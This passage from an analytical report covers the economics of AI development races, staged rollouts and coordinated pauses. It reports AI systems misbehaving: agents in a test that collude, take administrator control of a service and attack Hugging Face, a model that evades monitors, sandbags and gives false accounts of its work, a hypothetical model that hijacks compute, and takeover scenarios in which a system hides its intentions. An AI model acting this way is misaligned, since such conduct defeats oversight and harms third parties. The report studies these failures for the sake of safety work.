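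Now suppose the firms are level with each other and exactly at the threshold. If both race, their profits grow at α − β a year, but they face the hazard. If both pace, which here means advancing exactly as fast as the threshold, their profits grow at only g(α − β) and they face no hazard. With a constant hazard and a discount rate r for future profits, each unit of current profit is worth

- 1/(r − (α − β) + λ) if both firms race, and
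- 1/(r − g(α − β)) if both pace.

Pacing is worth more to both when

λ > (1 − g)(α − β).

The right-hand side is the profit growth firms give up by pacing. If α − β is 0.2 a year and g is 0.5, profits grow by 20% a year when both firms race and by 10% when both pace. The firms give up 10 percentage points of growth, so pacing benefits them only if it averts a hazard of more than 10% a year.

With a constant hazard just under 10% a year, the chance of disaster within ten years is about 63%. These two firms would still prefer to race because they count only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh point out that firms would pace more readily if they also counted any of the harm to other people.

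#### Why expectations can decide

Even when pacing together would pay both firms, each has to consider what happens if it slows down and the other doesn't. When both slow down, a firm loses the growth that comes from its own capability but is spared the damage that its rival's progress would have done. When the leading firm slows down alone, its rival keeps advancing, so the leader loses the growth and suffers the damage too. Slowing down alone is worthwhile for it only if

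λ > (1 − g)α.

With α at 0.3 and β at 0.1, which keeps α − β at 0.2, this higher cutoff is 15% a year. The two cutoffs give three regions:

| Hazard per year | What the firms can settle into |
|---|---|
| Below 10% | Racing only |
| 10% to 15% | Either racing or pacing |
| Above 15% | Pacing only |

Firms settle into a pattern when neither could gain by departing from it alone. Below 10%, a firm does better if both race than if both pace, and it does at least as well if it races while the other paces, so it gains by leaving a pacing agreement. If the firms also discount the future heavily enough, the threat of later retaliation can't hold them to an agreement. Above 15%, a leader gains by holding back for a while, even against a rival that never stops racing, because the danger it avoids is worth more than the lead it loses.

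Between the cutoffs, the result depends on what each firm expects the other to do. For one of the paper's numerical examples in this region, its formulas imply that two firms that are level would each earn about 16% more by pacing together than by racing. But a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns about 1.5% less than if it had raced from the start. A leader therefore slows down if it expects its rival to join in, and races if it doesn't. Either expectation comes true, even though the technology, the danger and the profits are the same in both cases.

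An agreement between developers would be most useful in this middle region, because it only has to change what they expect of each other. The firms could enforce it themselves if each threatened to race permanently after any breach, as long as neither could hide its progress for long. Below the lower cutoff, the agreement would need an outside enforcer, since both firms would be better off without it.

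Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs. If g rose from 0.5 to 0.75, they would fall to 5% and 7.5%, because the firms would give up less growth by pacing. If the frontier is already far past the threshold, a leader keeps racing even where pacing would otherwise be possible, because it would lose growth during a long wait for safety to catch up, and existing systems would remain dangerous in the meantime. Developers who delay an agreement could therefore find that it no longer holds, even if it would have held earlier.

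A similar argument may apply to countries. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states that each choose between racing towards superintelligence and pausing. It allows the harm from uncontrolled superintelligence to exceed the benefits of getting there first, unlike models in which winning is always worthwhile. If the harm is greater, self-interest could lead both states to a moratorium.

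### How much of the speed comes from competition

Fudenberg and Koh show when firms race, but not how much faster they go than they would under an agreement. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the Texas A&M University economist Gan tries to estimate the difference. He models three AI companies during a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company decides what share of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. The risk of catastrophe rises with capability and falls as safety knowledge builds up. A catastrophe at any company destroys the value of all three.

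If nothing goes wrong, one lab wins a commercial prize, and a lab that arrives earlier is more likely to win it. A lab that arrives a year before two rivals that are level with each other has a 55% chance of winning, compared with a one-in-three chance if all three arrive together.

In the model, racing labs get through the takeoff period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A rule that made every lab devote the same share of its computing power to capability research, chosen to maximise the labs' combined earnings, would lengthen the period to 69 months and lower the chance to about 6%. That share would be only 0.06%, which is closer to a pause than to a modest slowdown.

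These inputs are scenario assumptions, not estimates, as Gan says. He took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. He also assumed that racing labs use half their computing power for capability research, and set the strength of the contest so that the model would reproduce that share. The 18-month racing time is therefore an input, not a finding. The paper's results are the 69 months, the 6% and the explanation of the gap, and all of them depend on the assumptions.

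#### The prize and the hazard to others

Racing labs go faster than they would under the common rule because they are competing for the prize and because each lab counts only a third of the hazard its own speed adds, while the other two labs bear the rest. Gan calls the second effect the hazard externality. He removes each effect in turn to see what the labs would do without it.

| What acts on the labs | Computing power spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
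|---|---|---|---|
| Both forces | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| The contest only | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| The hazard externality only | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Neither (common rule) | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Gan's formula for arrival dates gives the 37 months, and he reports the other figures directly.

Removing the contest first cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. Removing the hazard externality first cuts it to 33%, so the contest accounts for only the remaining 39% of the gap. The contest's average share across the two orders is 65%. The order matters because the forces multiply each other. A lab that counts a third of the hazard effectively gives three times as much weight to everything it gains from speed, including its better odds of winning the prize. The paper therefore suggests that weakening either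 force would slow the labs a great deal, but it doesn't support the claim that competition for the prize causes 91% of the danger.

The split also changes with the assumed danger. When Gan lowers the chance of catastrophe at full speed from 75% to 25%, the contest explains 44% of the gap on average. When that chance is below about 12%, no strength of contest makes the labs choose the assumed 50% share, probably because ordinary impatience and the uncounted hazard would push them at least that fast on their own. If so, developers who think the danger is small would hurry even without a prize for being first.

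The number of labs also matters here. With the strength of the contest unchanged, the chance of catastrophe would be 53% with two labs, 75% with three, and 81% with four or five. This agrees with the simplest version of the model by Armstrong and colleagues, although the two models reach the result in different ways.

#### What one lab's restraint achieves

Gan then supposes that one of the three labs adopts the research share of the common rule while the other two choose their own. Its rivals cut their share from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That drop is 27% of what the same rule would achieve if it bound all three. Milder restraint by one lab achieves a similar proportion, with a 10% limit giving 30% of the benefit of a common 10% limit.

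Restraint by one lab therefore has some value in this model, and its rivals don't speed up to exploit it. Whether they would speed up in practice depends on the size of the prize. Gan finds that when all the labs are nearly level, rivals respond to a little restraint by slowing down if the prize is large compared with the rest of a lab's value, and by speeding up if it is small.

Under Gan's formulas, however, the restrained lab would arrive about four years after its rivals, and its chance of winning the prize would fall from a third to roughly 1%. It would gain by speeding up again, so Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge on speed wouldn't hold.

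Gan draws a similar conclusion about the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed in September 2026. It provides for safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed. When Gan makes every lab devote 25% of its computing power to safety instead of 5%, racing labs respond by also spending more on capability research, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 54%. If the labs also had a common limit on research, that chance would be 4%.

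The labs in this model are simpler than real ones in ways that could matter. Each chooses a single research share for the whole period, so it can't slow down after a scare or speed up when a rival cheats. It also earns nothing from customers during that period. Such revenue could make a lab more patient or give it another reason to release products early.

### People playing the race

The models assume that developers calculate correctly. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a simple race. They recruited participants online and paired them as rival companies. In each round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and also earned them more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after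 that each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied shared it. But a winner who had played Unsafe might suffer a setback and lose all the earnings from the game. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to the number of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, reaching 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, if the player chose it in every round.

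The game has three regions much like Fudenberg and Koh's. Suppose players could only be always Safe or always Unsafe, and the race lasted nine rounds, its expected length. Two Safe players would each expect 59 units. A player who switched to Unsafe would expect 121.6 units before allowing for the setback, and so would gain by switching unless the maximum risk is above about 51%. If both players are Unsafe, neither gains by switching to Safe until the maximum risk passes about 92%. Only Unsafe play is therefore stable at a maximum risk of 10%, while both patterns are stable at 60% and 90%.

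The main analysis covered 338 people and 2,888 decisions. Participants chose Unsafe 64.0% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, 55.8% when it was 60% and 56.4% when it was 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but they weren't. A participant's general willingness to gamble, measured in a separate task, didn't predict their choices in the race either. Players in the 10% group, which the researchers added later, took somewhat more risks than the others.

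The rival's previous move was a better predictor of a player's choice. In one of the main regressions, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had chosen it in the previous round. This fits the idea that expectations about a rival can matter more than the danger itself. It also suggests that one careless developer could make others careless, and that visible caution might spread too.

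The evidence for this is weaker than the size of the effect suggests. The researchers looked for the pattern only after their original predictions had failed. The estimate from the type of regression they had planned beforehand is less than half as large as in the comparable main analysis, and it narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. The finding in the paper's title, that players who fall behind take more risks, is even less certain because it is significant in only some versions of the analysis.

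The experiment also doesn't test whether people hold back from a disaster that would ruin both sides, because a reckless winner lost everything in a setback but the loser was unharmed. The stakes were only a few pounds won over nine or ten rounds, far less than a company's future. Still, the results show that many people keep taking risks in a race even when they will probably lose the prize if they win that way.

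Researchers have since had AI systems play the same game. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which also extends the game to more than two companies, reports that frontier language models followed more extreme policies than people did. Simulated races between language models may therefore be a poor guide to how human executives would behave.

### What the models leave out

In all three models, a developer is a single decision-maker with a fixed goal. Real companies have employees who may leave, boards that may overrule the chief executive, and leaders who may care about a catastrophe for reasons other than lost profit. Such motives would make restraint easier than the models predict, and may help explain why Anthropic accepted costly delays in the autumn of 2026.

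Another omission works in the opposite direction. In these models, developers that advance at the same speed are equally dangerous, and greater fear of a disaster makes a developer more cautious. But if a developer believes it is more careful than its rivals, greater fear will make it more eager to reach powerful AI before they do. This is the last of Carlsmith's seven motives for deployment. If several developers each believe they are more careful than the others, their shared fear speeds up the race.

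The models also assume that developers agree on how large the danger is, but published estimates differ widely. Besides the 75% from the AI Futures Project, Gan cites a group of forecasters who put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5% to 10%. These figures refer to different events and periods, so they aren't directly comparable, but developers who disagree this much could easily fall on opposite sides of a cutoff.

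Suppose that, of the two firms with cutoffs of 10% and 15% a year, one believes the hazard is 20% and the other believes it is 5%. The optimistic firm races because racing seems worthwhile to it whatever its rival does. Once the optimistic firm leads, the worried firm can no longer reduce the hazard by slowing down, because the danger depends on the leader. Slowing down would only make it lose ground. So the worried firm may race too, even though it considers the conditions far too dangerous, and the optimistic firm sets the pace for both. If new evidence persuaded the optimistic firm that the hazard was 12%, both firms would expect to gain from pacing together, and an agreement could hold even though the prize and the technology had not changed.

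## What can a staged rollout catch, and what does it miss?

Developers who disagree about how dangerous a model is need evidence, and a staged rollout is one way to collect it while few people are exposed. It protects people only from faults that appear while access is still narrow, and only if someone recognises them while the developer can still withdraw the model.

### From internal use to open weights

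A complete rollout has five stages, though companies divide them differently and often skip some.

| Stage | Who has access | What the developer measures | What should stop the next step | What the developer can still undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Employees and the company's own AI agents | Dangerous abilities, honesty, whether the model stays within its task | Signs that the model deceives people or gets round restrictions | Access to the model, but not harm to outsiders or the effects of work it has done |
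| Outside testers | Hired specialists, auditors, sometimes public bodies | How easily people can defeat the safeguards | A way of defeating them that the developer cannot block | The testers' access |
| Selected customers | Vetted organisations | Faults in real work, and what customers try to do | Serious incidents, or more alarms than staff can investigate | Access, features and permissions, at some cost to customers |
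| General access | Paying users and the public | Rare faults, misuse, effects of heavy use | Any danger that the company can contain only by keeping control of the model | The same, at a much higher cost to customers |
| Open weights | Anyone who downloads the parameters | Only what other people report | There is no next step | Nothing that people have already downloaded |

OpenAI and Anthropic stop at general access with their leading models.

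A stage works as a check only if the company has decided beforehand which results would stop it from moving to the next stage. Otherwise its staff must decide while customers are waiting and perhaps just after a rival has launched. In *Deployment corrections*, a study for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) recommend setting thresholds in advance. In one of their examples, a company learns that someone has used its model to design a dangerous new pathogen. It keeps the model running only for customers such as emergency services and moves everyone else to an older model until it solves the problem.

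### How a developer takes a model back

O'Brien and colleagues describe five ways to correct a model already in use. A developer can restrict who uses it, by blocking particular people or admitting only those on an approved list. It can limit how often they use it. It can remove abilities or features, for instance by filtering dangerous answers or stopping the model from setting itself new goals. It can forbid risky applications or cut the model off from tools such as web browsing. As a last resort, it can shut the model down, which may mean withdrawing it from sale or destroying it.

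An invented incident in the same study shows how these might work together. A model with internet access has been on sale for a week when a user asks it to develop a universal antiviral drug. To get more computing power, the copy working on this hijacks requests that customers have sent to other copies. Customers start to receive answers unrelated to their questions. Once complaints pass 3% of answers, an automatic rule cuts off everyone except a short list of essential users, who continue to get strange answers. The night team works out that there has been a hack and shuts the model down before dawn, while the chief executive is asleep. The company's plan allows the team to act alone.

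The developer in this story then asks its competitors not to release a new model trained with more than 70% as much computing power as the faulty model, or give an existing one internet access, until researchers have a test for the fault. A competitor that refuses could gain the customers who have just lost their service. As one remedy, O'Brien and colleagues mention a mutual insurance club, like those shipowners use, that would cover part of a company's losses when it has to withdraw a model.

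Models also become harder to withdraw the longer people use them. Microsoft took down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta took down Galactica, a model for scientific writing, after three days. Hardly anyone had built anything on them by then. If a power company has relied on a model for a year, switching it off could be dangerous. The study therefore recommends that contracts give the developer the right to withdraw a model, and that customers in critical industries keep a substitute ready, such as an older model, ordinary software or people.

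O'Brien and colleagues exclude open-weight models from their framework, because none of these tools works on them.

### How likely a stage is to reveal a fault

Suppose that a fault appears on average once in 100,000 sessions, a session being one continuous use of the model. If p is the chance of the fault in each session and the sessions are independent, the chance that it appears at least once in n sessions is

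1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to 1 − exp(−np) when p is small.

| Sessions in the stage | Expected number of cases | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 300,000 | 3 | 95% |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | over 99.99% |

A stage of 10,000 sessions will therefore probably show no cases even though the fault is there. After n sessions without a case, developers can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 3/n, which is about one in 3,300 for 10,000 sessions. At a rate just under that limit, 100 million public sessions would produce about 30,000 cases.

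These figures assume that somebody recognises the fault whenever it occurs. In the story about the antiviral drug, only about a tenth of the strange answers reach a person who could report them, because other software receives the rest. If people recognise one case in ten, a stage of a million sessions yields one recognised case on average, and the chance of at least one falls from near certainty to 63%. The share of cases people recognise could be much lower for a model that gives plausible but false accounts of its own work.

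OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published the day GPT-6 Astra was released, describes a simulation with more than 54,000 coding tasks from the company's own staff. Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A sample of this size is good for comparing fairly common faults, but it has only about a 42% chance of including a fault that occurs once in 100,000 tasks.

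A developer can collect more sessions by waiting longer or by admitting more people. At 10,000 sessions a day, it would need a month to reach the 300,000 that give a 95% chance of seeing the fault. Waiting that month would put it at less of a disadvantage if its competitors had also agreed to minimum stage lengths. Developers could also share what they find. If three companies' models had the same fault and each company ran a stage of 10,000 sessions, the chance that at least one would see it would be 26%, compared with 10% for a single company.

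Admitting more people to a stage produces evidence sooner, but people can get hurt in the sessions that produce it. That risk is acceptable when a fault does limited damage each time, such as deleting a customer's files. If the first occurrence could be a catastrophe, a stage large enough to reveal the fault could also cause the catastrophe.

### Faults that no small stage contains

The formula treats a fault as equally likely to appear in every session, whether in a trial or after general release. This is wrong for some of the most worrying faults, which have a close to zero chance of appearing in an early stage, so running more sessions of the same kind does almost nothing to help catch them.

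A staged rollout can miss faults that appear only with heavy use. O'Brien and colleagues imagine a company that, after a long period of safe operation, raises the number of requests customers may send per hour. Under the old limit, autonomous agents were useless because they stalled a few minutes into each hour. Under the new one they work, and someone soon uses them to destabilise a small country's government. The model is the same, but no number of sessions under the old limit would have revealed the problem. Some harms also build up slowly, as when an industry comes to depend on AI and loses the people who could do the work without it.

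Other faults appear only when several copies of a model interact. If 10,000 copies will eventually work side by side, they form about 50 million pairs. A trial with 100 copies has 1% of the copies but only 4,950 pairs, or about 0.01% of the total. For faults that require three copies, the trial includes about one in a million of the possible groups. If the developer tests each copy separately, it tests none of these pairs or groups.

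The hardest case for a staged rollout is a system that would misbehave only if it could succeed. In Cotra's and Carlsmith's accounts of takeover, a system that wants power has a reason to cooperate until resistance would work. Such a system would behave well at every early stage and start to misbehave only at a level of access that the developer doesn't know in advance. Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test. Granting permissions gradually still helps somewhat, because a system without access to money, servers or other agents is less likely to succeed, but customers want agents with that access.

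Developers can try to make the misbehaviour appear earlier by staging false opportunities for it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) calls such tests "honeypots", including the one in which GPT-6 Astra stayed within its authorised target. These tests are informative to the extent that the model mistakes the staged opportunity for a real one.

Monitoring can also fail. OpenAI monitors its models' written reasoning as they work, and it reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. When researchers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform on a test without being detected, and it got some acts of sabotage past them. Astra was following instructions, so these results don't show that it would do so on its own. But when the monitors flag nothing, that is weaker evidence of good behaviour than it was for the previous model.

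### GPT-2, Mythos Preview and Astra

OpenAI made staged release well known in 2019 with GPT-2, a text-writing model that is very weak by today's standards. In February it published only a small version, because it worried that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news and spam. Larger versions followed in May and August, and the full one in November. During those nine months, OpenAI and outside researchers studied misuse and tried to build detectors for machine-written text. In August, before the full GPT-2 was out, two computer scientists from Brown University published a model of about the same size that they had trained themselves.

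When OpenAI published the full GPT-2 model, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. The delay may have given people time to prepare, but the lack of evidence fits equally well with the model never having been very dangerous. OpenAI published the weights of every version, so it could not withdraw a version after releasing it, only delay the next.

Anthropic had a more definite purpose when it restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The model was strikingly good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and Anthropic wrote in its safety assessment that it withheld general access because the leap in capability was so large. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, the company assembled a consortium called Project Glasswing, which included Amazon Web Services, to strengthen existing software against such abilities. These repairs protect people from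 any company's model, so the delay was useful even if rivals continued their own work, provided that none of them released an unrestricted equivalent before the repairs were finished.

Anthropic also needed time to build safeguards that detect and block dangerous answers. In a statement quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, it said it would first try them on a less risky Opus model. This is a sensible way to find ordinary defects in a filter, but a filter that works on the weaker model may not work on the stronger one.

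Less than three months after the restriction began, Anthropic released a model of the same class for general use. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that the public version, Fable 5, has safeguards against infrastructure hacking and sensitive biology questions. A small group of defenders and infrastructure providers received Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted.

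OpenAI did not match the restriction straight away. In April it was preparing a cybersecurity product for selected partners, which extended a programme it had started in February, before Mythos Preview appeared. Some readers mistook this for a staged release of a new model. Claw Times, a minor news site, reports that Axios corrected a headline that said so.

By September OpenAI was doing something much closer to it. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) compares Astra's limited release to that of Mythos and says businesses went first so they could fix vulnerabilities. OpenAI used the model internally for weeks before giving a small group access to its full hacking abilities. Fortune (2026) reports that the group included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, but that OpenAI declined to name the organisations. Paying customers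 got a more restricted version.

OpenAI spent the weeks before release on safeguards against misuse and against unauthorised actions by the model itself. In its tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That leaves 8.5% for separate filters to catch. OpenAI also extended its internal monitor to customers. The monitor checks an agent's reasoning and actions and halts work that looks unauthorised, so correction can continue task by task after release. OpenAI did not publish any result from the first customers that would have stopped the general release. The general release came only a few days after those customers got access, so serious problems would have had to be frequent or obvious for anyone to act on them in that time.

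Astra had a close rival from the start, since OpenAI sold it at the same price as Anthropic's Fable models, which were already public. Apparently without any agreement, the two companies had settled on much the same arrangement, with a guarded version for everyone and a stronger one for vetted defenders. It helps that this arrangement makes money. Fortune describes defensive cybersecurity as a revenue stream that OpenAI regards as critical, and vetted customers will pay for early access to a model that can find flaws in software. A company that holds back a model because it deceives its users has no such income to make up for the delay, since nobody wants early access to that model.

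### A break-in before any release decision

Even the strictest limits on sales would not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, because the agents responsible were taking a test inside OpenAI. According to OpenAI's technical report, most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and never meant to release. The rest came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already buy. OpenAI had switched off the customer version's safeguards for the test, so the checks the model had passed for release did not apply to the version being tested.

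The test measured how well agents could exploit flaws in software. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and some of those were probably impossible. OpenAI meant to keep the agents off the internet and isolated from one another, but agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat and discovered each other in the process.

Two researchers from METR, which evaluates frontier models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. Around 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. They divided up the work, and some joined experiments that put their own task at risk but produced information for the group. METR concludes that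 together they reached milestones none could have reached alone.

Tests of one agent at a time would have revealed the cheating but not the joint attack. Tests on easy tasks would have been little better, since 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were unsolved ones, which made up only 22% of the test. A developer who watches a model work through a thousand sessions of solvable tasks learns little about what it does when it cannot succeed honestly.

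Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises OpenAI's report as an account of warning signs the company missed or failed to act on. In May, agents in training were already leaving notes for one another and getting onto the internet, and an internal team noticed some of this. On 27 June an alarm led staff to agents misusing an internal software service, but those on duty advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, after the service crashed, OpenAI discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it. The company closed the routes they had used and resumed testing on 7 July. The next day agents found another way to communicate and reached the internet again.

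People noticed parts of the problem several times, but the leaders responsible for incidents did not understand what the messages meant, and the repair lasted about a day. The intrusion ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face announced it on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI linked it to its own agents on 20 July, after a new alarm, and then stopped the tests. It shut down the research model and related models over the following days, and on 29 July it found one more version still running. Correction eventually succeeded on machines that OpenAI controlled, but it could not undo what the agents had done to Hugging Face.

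OpenAI set the scope of METR's inquiry, which left out the earlier incidents in training and the company's own response. The history of missed warnings therefore comes mainly from OpenAI's own account, though a company has little reason to invent failures of its own. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from the published text, but METR says that, apart from the removals marked there, OpenAI cut nothing important to METR's conclusions. OpenAI writes that the agents were looking for solutions to steal, while METR thinks they mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked. Researchers would need to settle which motive is right to know which behaviour to train away.

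OpenAI argues that its customers were better protected than its test environment. When it later ran its product safeguards on records of the incident, they flagged most of the dangerous actions. OpenAI may well be right, but that strengthens the case against relying on release gates, because the company already had this protection and reserved it for released products, while the harm occurred during testing.

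OpenAI has since started running some of its checks earlier. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), written in August while OpenAI was holding back some training, promised stronger safeguards "across all stages of the training process". Astra and similar models now have to pass an alignment test before employees may use them, and a law could require the same of every developer. But the notes that agents left for one another in May came from training runs, before a check on internal use would normally happen. To catch behaviour like that, a developer has to monitor the training itself and be willing to interrupt it.

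## How would a shared pause work, and would it be lawful?

When a developer stops training a model because it has found a dangerous ability, its rivals may be only months from building a model with the same ability. In a shared pause, those rivals would stop too. The most detailed plan for one is still *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023), which proposes that all frontier developers halt certain work whenever any of them discovers a sufficiently dangerous ability in a model. They would resume only after the ability had been analysed and safeguards put in place.

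A better-known call for a pause, also from 2023, had no such trigger. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from technology, published an open letter asking developers to stop training their most powerful models for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no company paused. Nicholas Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, thinks none did because no company could be confident that the others would follow. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026), he calls Alaga and Schuett's plan the most developed proposal so far. Its main attraction is that developers can agree on which test result would persuade them to stop without first agreeing on how dangerous AI is.

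### From a failed test to a restart

The plan has five steps. First, developers or outside assessors test each frontier model for dangerous abilities, such as manipulating people, finding flaws in software or helping to create biological weapons.

Second, if a model fails, its developer stops training it and does not release it. The developer also stops work on similar models, restricts access to any already on sale, and holds back related research papers so that nobody can use them to build the same thing. Alaga and Schuett are less sure whether it should also stop the research. Since nobody can restrict access to a model that people have already downloaded, they want participating developers not to publish the weights of frontier models.

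Third, the other developers hear of the failure and apply the same restrictions to their own similar models. The news could come from the developer itself, a public announcement, or a third party such as an auditor.

In the fourth step, the developer isolates the model, guards it more closely against theft and works out why it failed. It then tries to make the model safer by retraining it and adding controls, which might include a staged rollout. Finally, work resumes when the model reaches a safety threshold. Alaga and Schuett suggest setting this threshold higher than the one that triggered the pause, so the model must pass harder and more varied tests than the ones it failed.

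They don't define how dangerous a result has to be before it counts as a failure, or which models are "similar". Two models could be similar in size, design, training data or the computing power used to train them. Under a narrow definition of "similar", a rival could carry on with a differently built model that has the same dangerous ability, while under a broad one a single failure could stop the whole industry.

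The plan also focuses on models' abilities, but the best-known failures of 2026 concerned how models tended to behave. GPT-6.1 Astra gave false accounts of its work and acted without permission. A test for dangerous abilities would not necessarily have caught either fault, so OpenAI could have found both without the plan requiring any other developer to pause. Alaga and Schuett say that alignment tests could also trigger a pause, but they don't work out how.

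### Four ways to make developers stop

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of their plan, which differ mainly in who can make a developer stop.

| Version | Who tests the models | What makes a developer stop | Who decides when work resumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Developers, outside assessors or both | Public pressure and whistleblowers | Each developer |
| Pausing agreement | An outside auditor | A contract with penalties, which the developers monitor themselves | The developers together |
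| Mutual auditor | One auditor for all developers | Each developer's contract with the auditor | The auditor |
| Pausing requirement | An outside auditor | A regulator that can investigate and impose fines | The regulator |

The voluntary version is the easiest to start, because developers already test their models and the public already expects them to act on the results. It can also adapt quickly, since nobody has to amend a contract or a law. But a developer under commercial pressure can ignore its critics, choose tests that its model will pass, or decline to publish embarrassing results. Even one developer that doesn't take part might cause severe harm. Alaga and Schuett prefer every other version to this one.

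A contract would be a firmer commitment, but Alaga and Schuett doubt that developers would sign one. Courts in many countries also find it hard to force a company to do what it promised, so a developer might break the contract and pay the penalty. If pausing would cost it $3 billion in sales and the penalty were $1 billion, breaking the contract would be cheaper, leaving aside the damage to its reputation. Even if developers kept to the contract, private companies would be managing a threat to public safety with little public oversight. Alaga and Schuett suggest instead that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, could make a commitment to pause a condition of membership.

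Alaga and Schuett think the mutual auditor comes closest to being both useful and achievable. One organisation would test all participants' models in the same way and tell every participant when a model fails. It would have less reason than a developer to overlook a bad result, and its access to the models would help it check that work had stopped. However, its decisions could cost a company billions of dollars, and developers may not want to give one organisation that much power. Testing is also risky, because an assessor has to try to draw out the behaviour it is worried about. Alaga and Schuett compare this to experiments that make a virus more dangerous in order to study it.

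If each developer hired its own auditor, no auditor would have as much power as a single shared one, and different tests might reveal different faults. But the auditors would find it hard to agree on what counts as a failure, and a developer that had fallen behind might welcome a failed test because the pause would give it time to catch up.

In the fourth version, the law requires developers to commission tests, report failures and stop. A regulator tells the other developers about the failure and decides when everyone may resume. This is a form of legal gate, and how well it works depends on what the regulator knows and which developers it can reach.

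### False alarms and missed dangers

A plan in which any failure stops everyone will produce more false alarms than a plan in which each developer stops alone. Suppose that five developers each test four frontier models a year, and that a harmless model has a 2% chance of failing. If the results are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is

1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%.

At that rate, false alarms would pause the industry about once every three years, and companies would soon lose patience with the agreement. If the false alarm rate for each model were 0.2%, the yearly chance of a needless pause would be about 4%. This is one reason to reserve the pause for very serious results, as Alaga and Schuett recommend. But a higher threshold for failing a model would also miss more dangerous models.

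As with staged rollouts, several developers are more likely than one to find a danger that their models share, if their tests differ. Suppose five models have the same dangerous ability and each test has a 30% chance of revealing it. The chance that at least one of five independent tests reveals it is about 83%. If one auditor runs the same test on all five models, the chance could stay close to 30%. Several auditors are therefore more likely to notice something unexpected, although their results are harder to compare than a single auditor's.

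A shared pause also requires deciding who judges an ambiguous result. Developers know their own models best but have the most to lose from a pause, while their rivals may have the opposite interest. In a survey of 51 experts that Alaga and Schuett cite, having developers scrutinize one another was among the least popular safety measures, though it still drew more agreement than disagreement. Pausing itself had much stronger support, with 93% saying that developers should do so if they detected sufficiently dangerous abilities.

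The judge matters again at the end of the pause. Alaga and Schuett expect that, without a binding commitment, the other developers would want to restart before the one whose model failed. Their own models may not have failed, and every week of waiting costs them money. But if they restart early, only the developer that reported the problem falls behind, which would give it good reason not to report the next one.

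### Anthropic's conditions

In June 2026 Anthropic's research institute argued, in an essay on recursive self-improvement, that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily stop frontier development. The institute said that Anthropic expected to slow or pause its own development if other developers at or near the frontier did the same and everyone could verify it.

The conditions Felstead quotes are demanding. The pause would have to include "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in multiple countries", all stopping under the same conditions. Each would have to be able to verify that the others had stopped. They would need to agree in advance on what starts the pause, what ends it and who adjudicates. Anthropic thought that if it stopped alone, another company would take the lead and nothing else would change. It also warned that a slowdown that let the least cautious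 developers catch up could leave everyone less safe.

Most of this fits Alaga and Schuett's plan, but the requirement that several countries be involved goes further. A contract or an American law might bind American developers, but neither would bind a Chinese company that declined to join. The conditions also make the offer hard to test, because Anthropic can continue at full speed without breaking its word as long as nobody can verify a pause.

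By November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, sounded less open to the idea. In his second essay on pacing, he calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might get to powerful AI first. Zvi takes him to mean a pause by American companies that China doesn't join. Opposing that would be compatible with the June offer. Zvi would like Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone.

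### OpenAI's proposed limit

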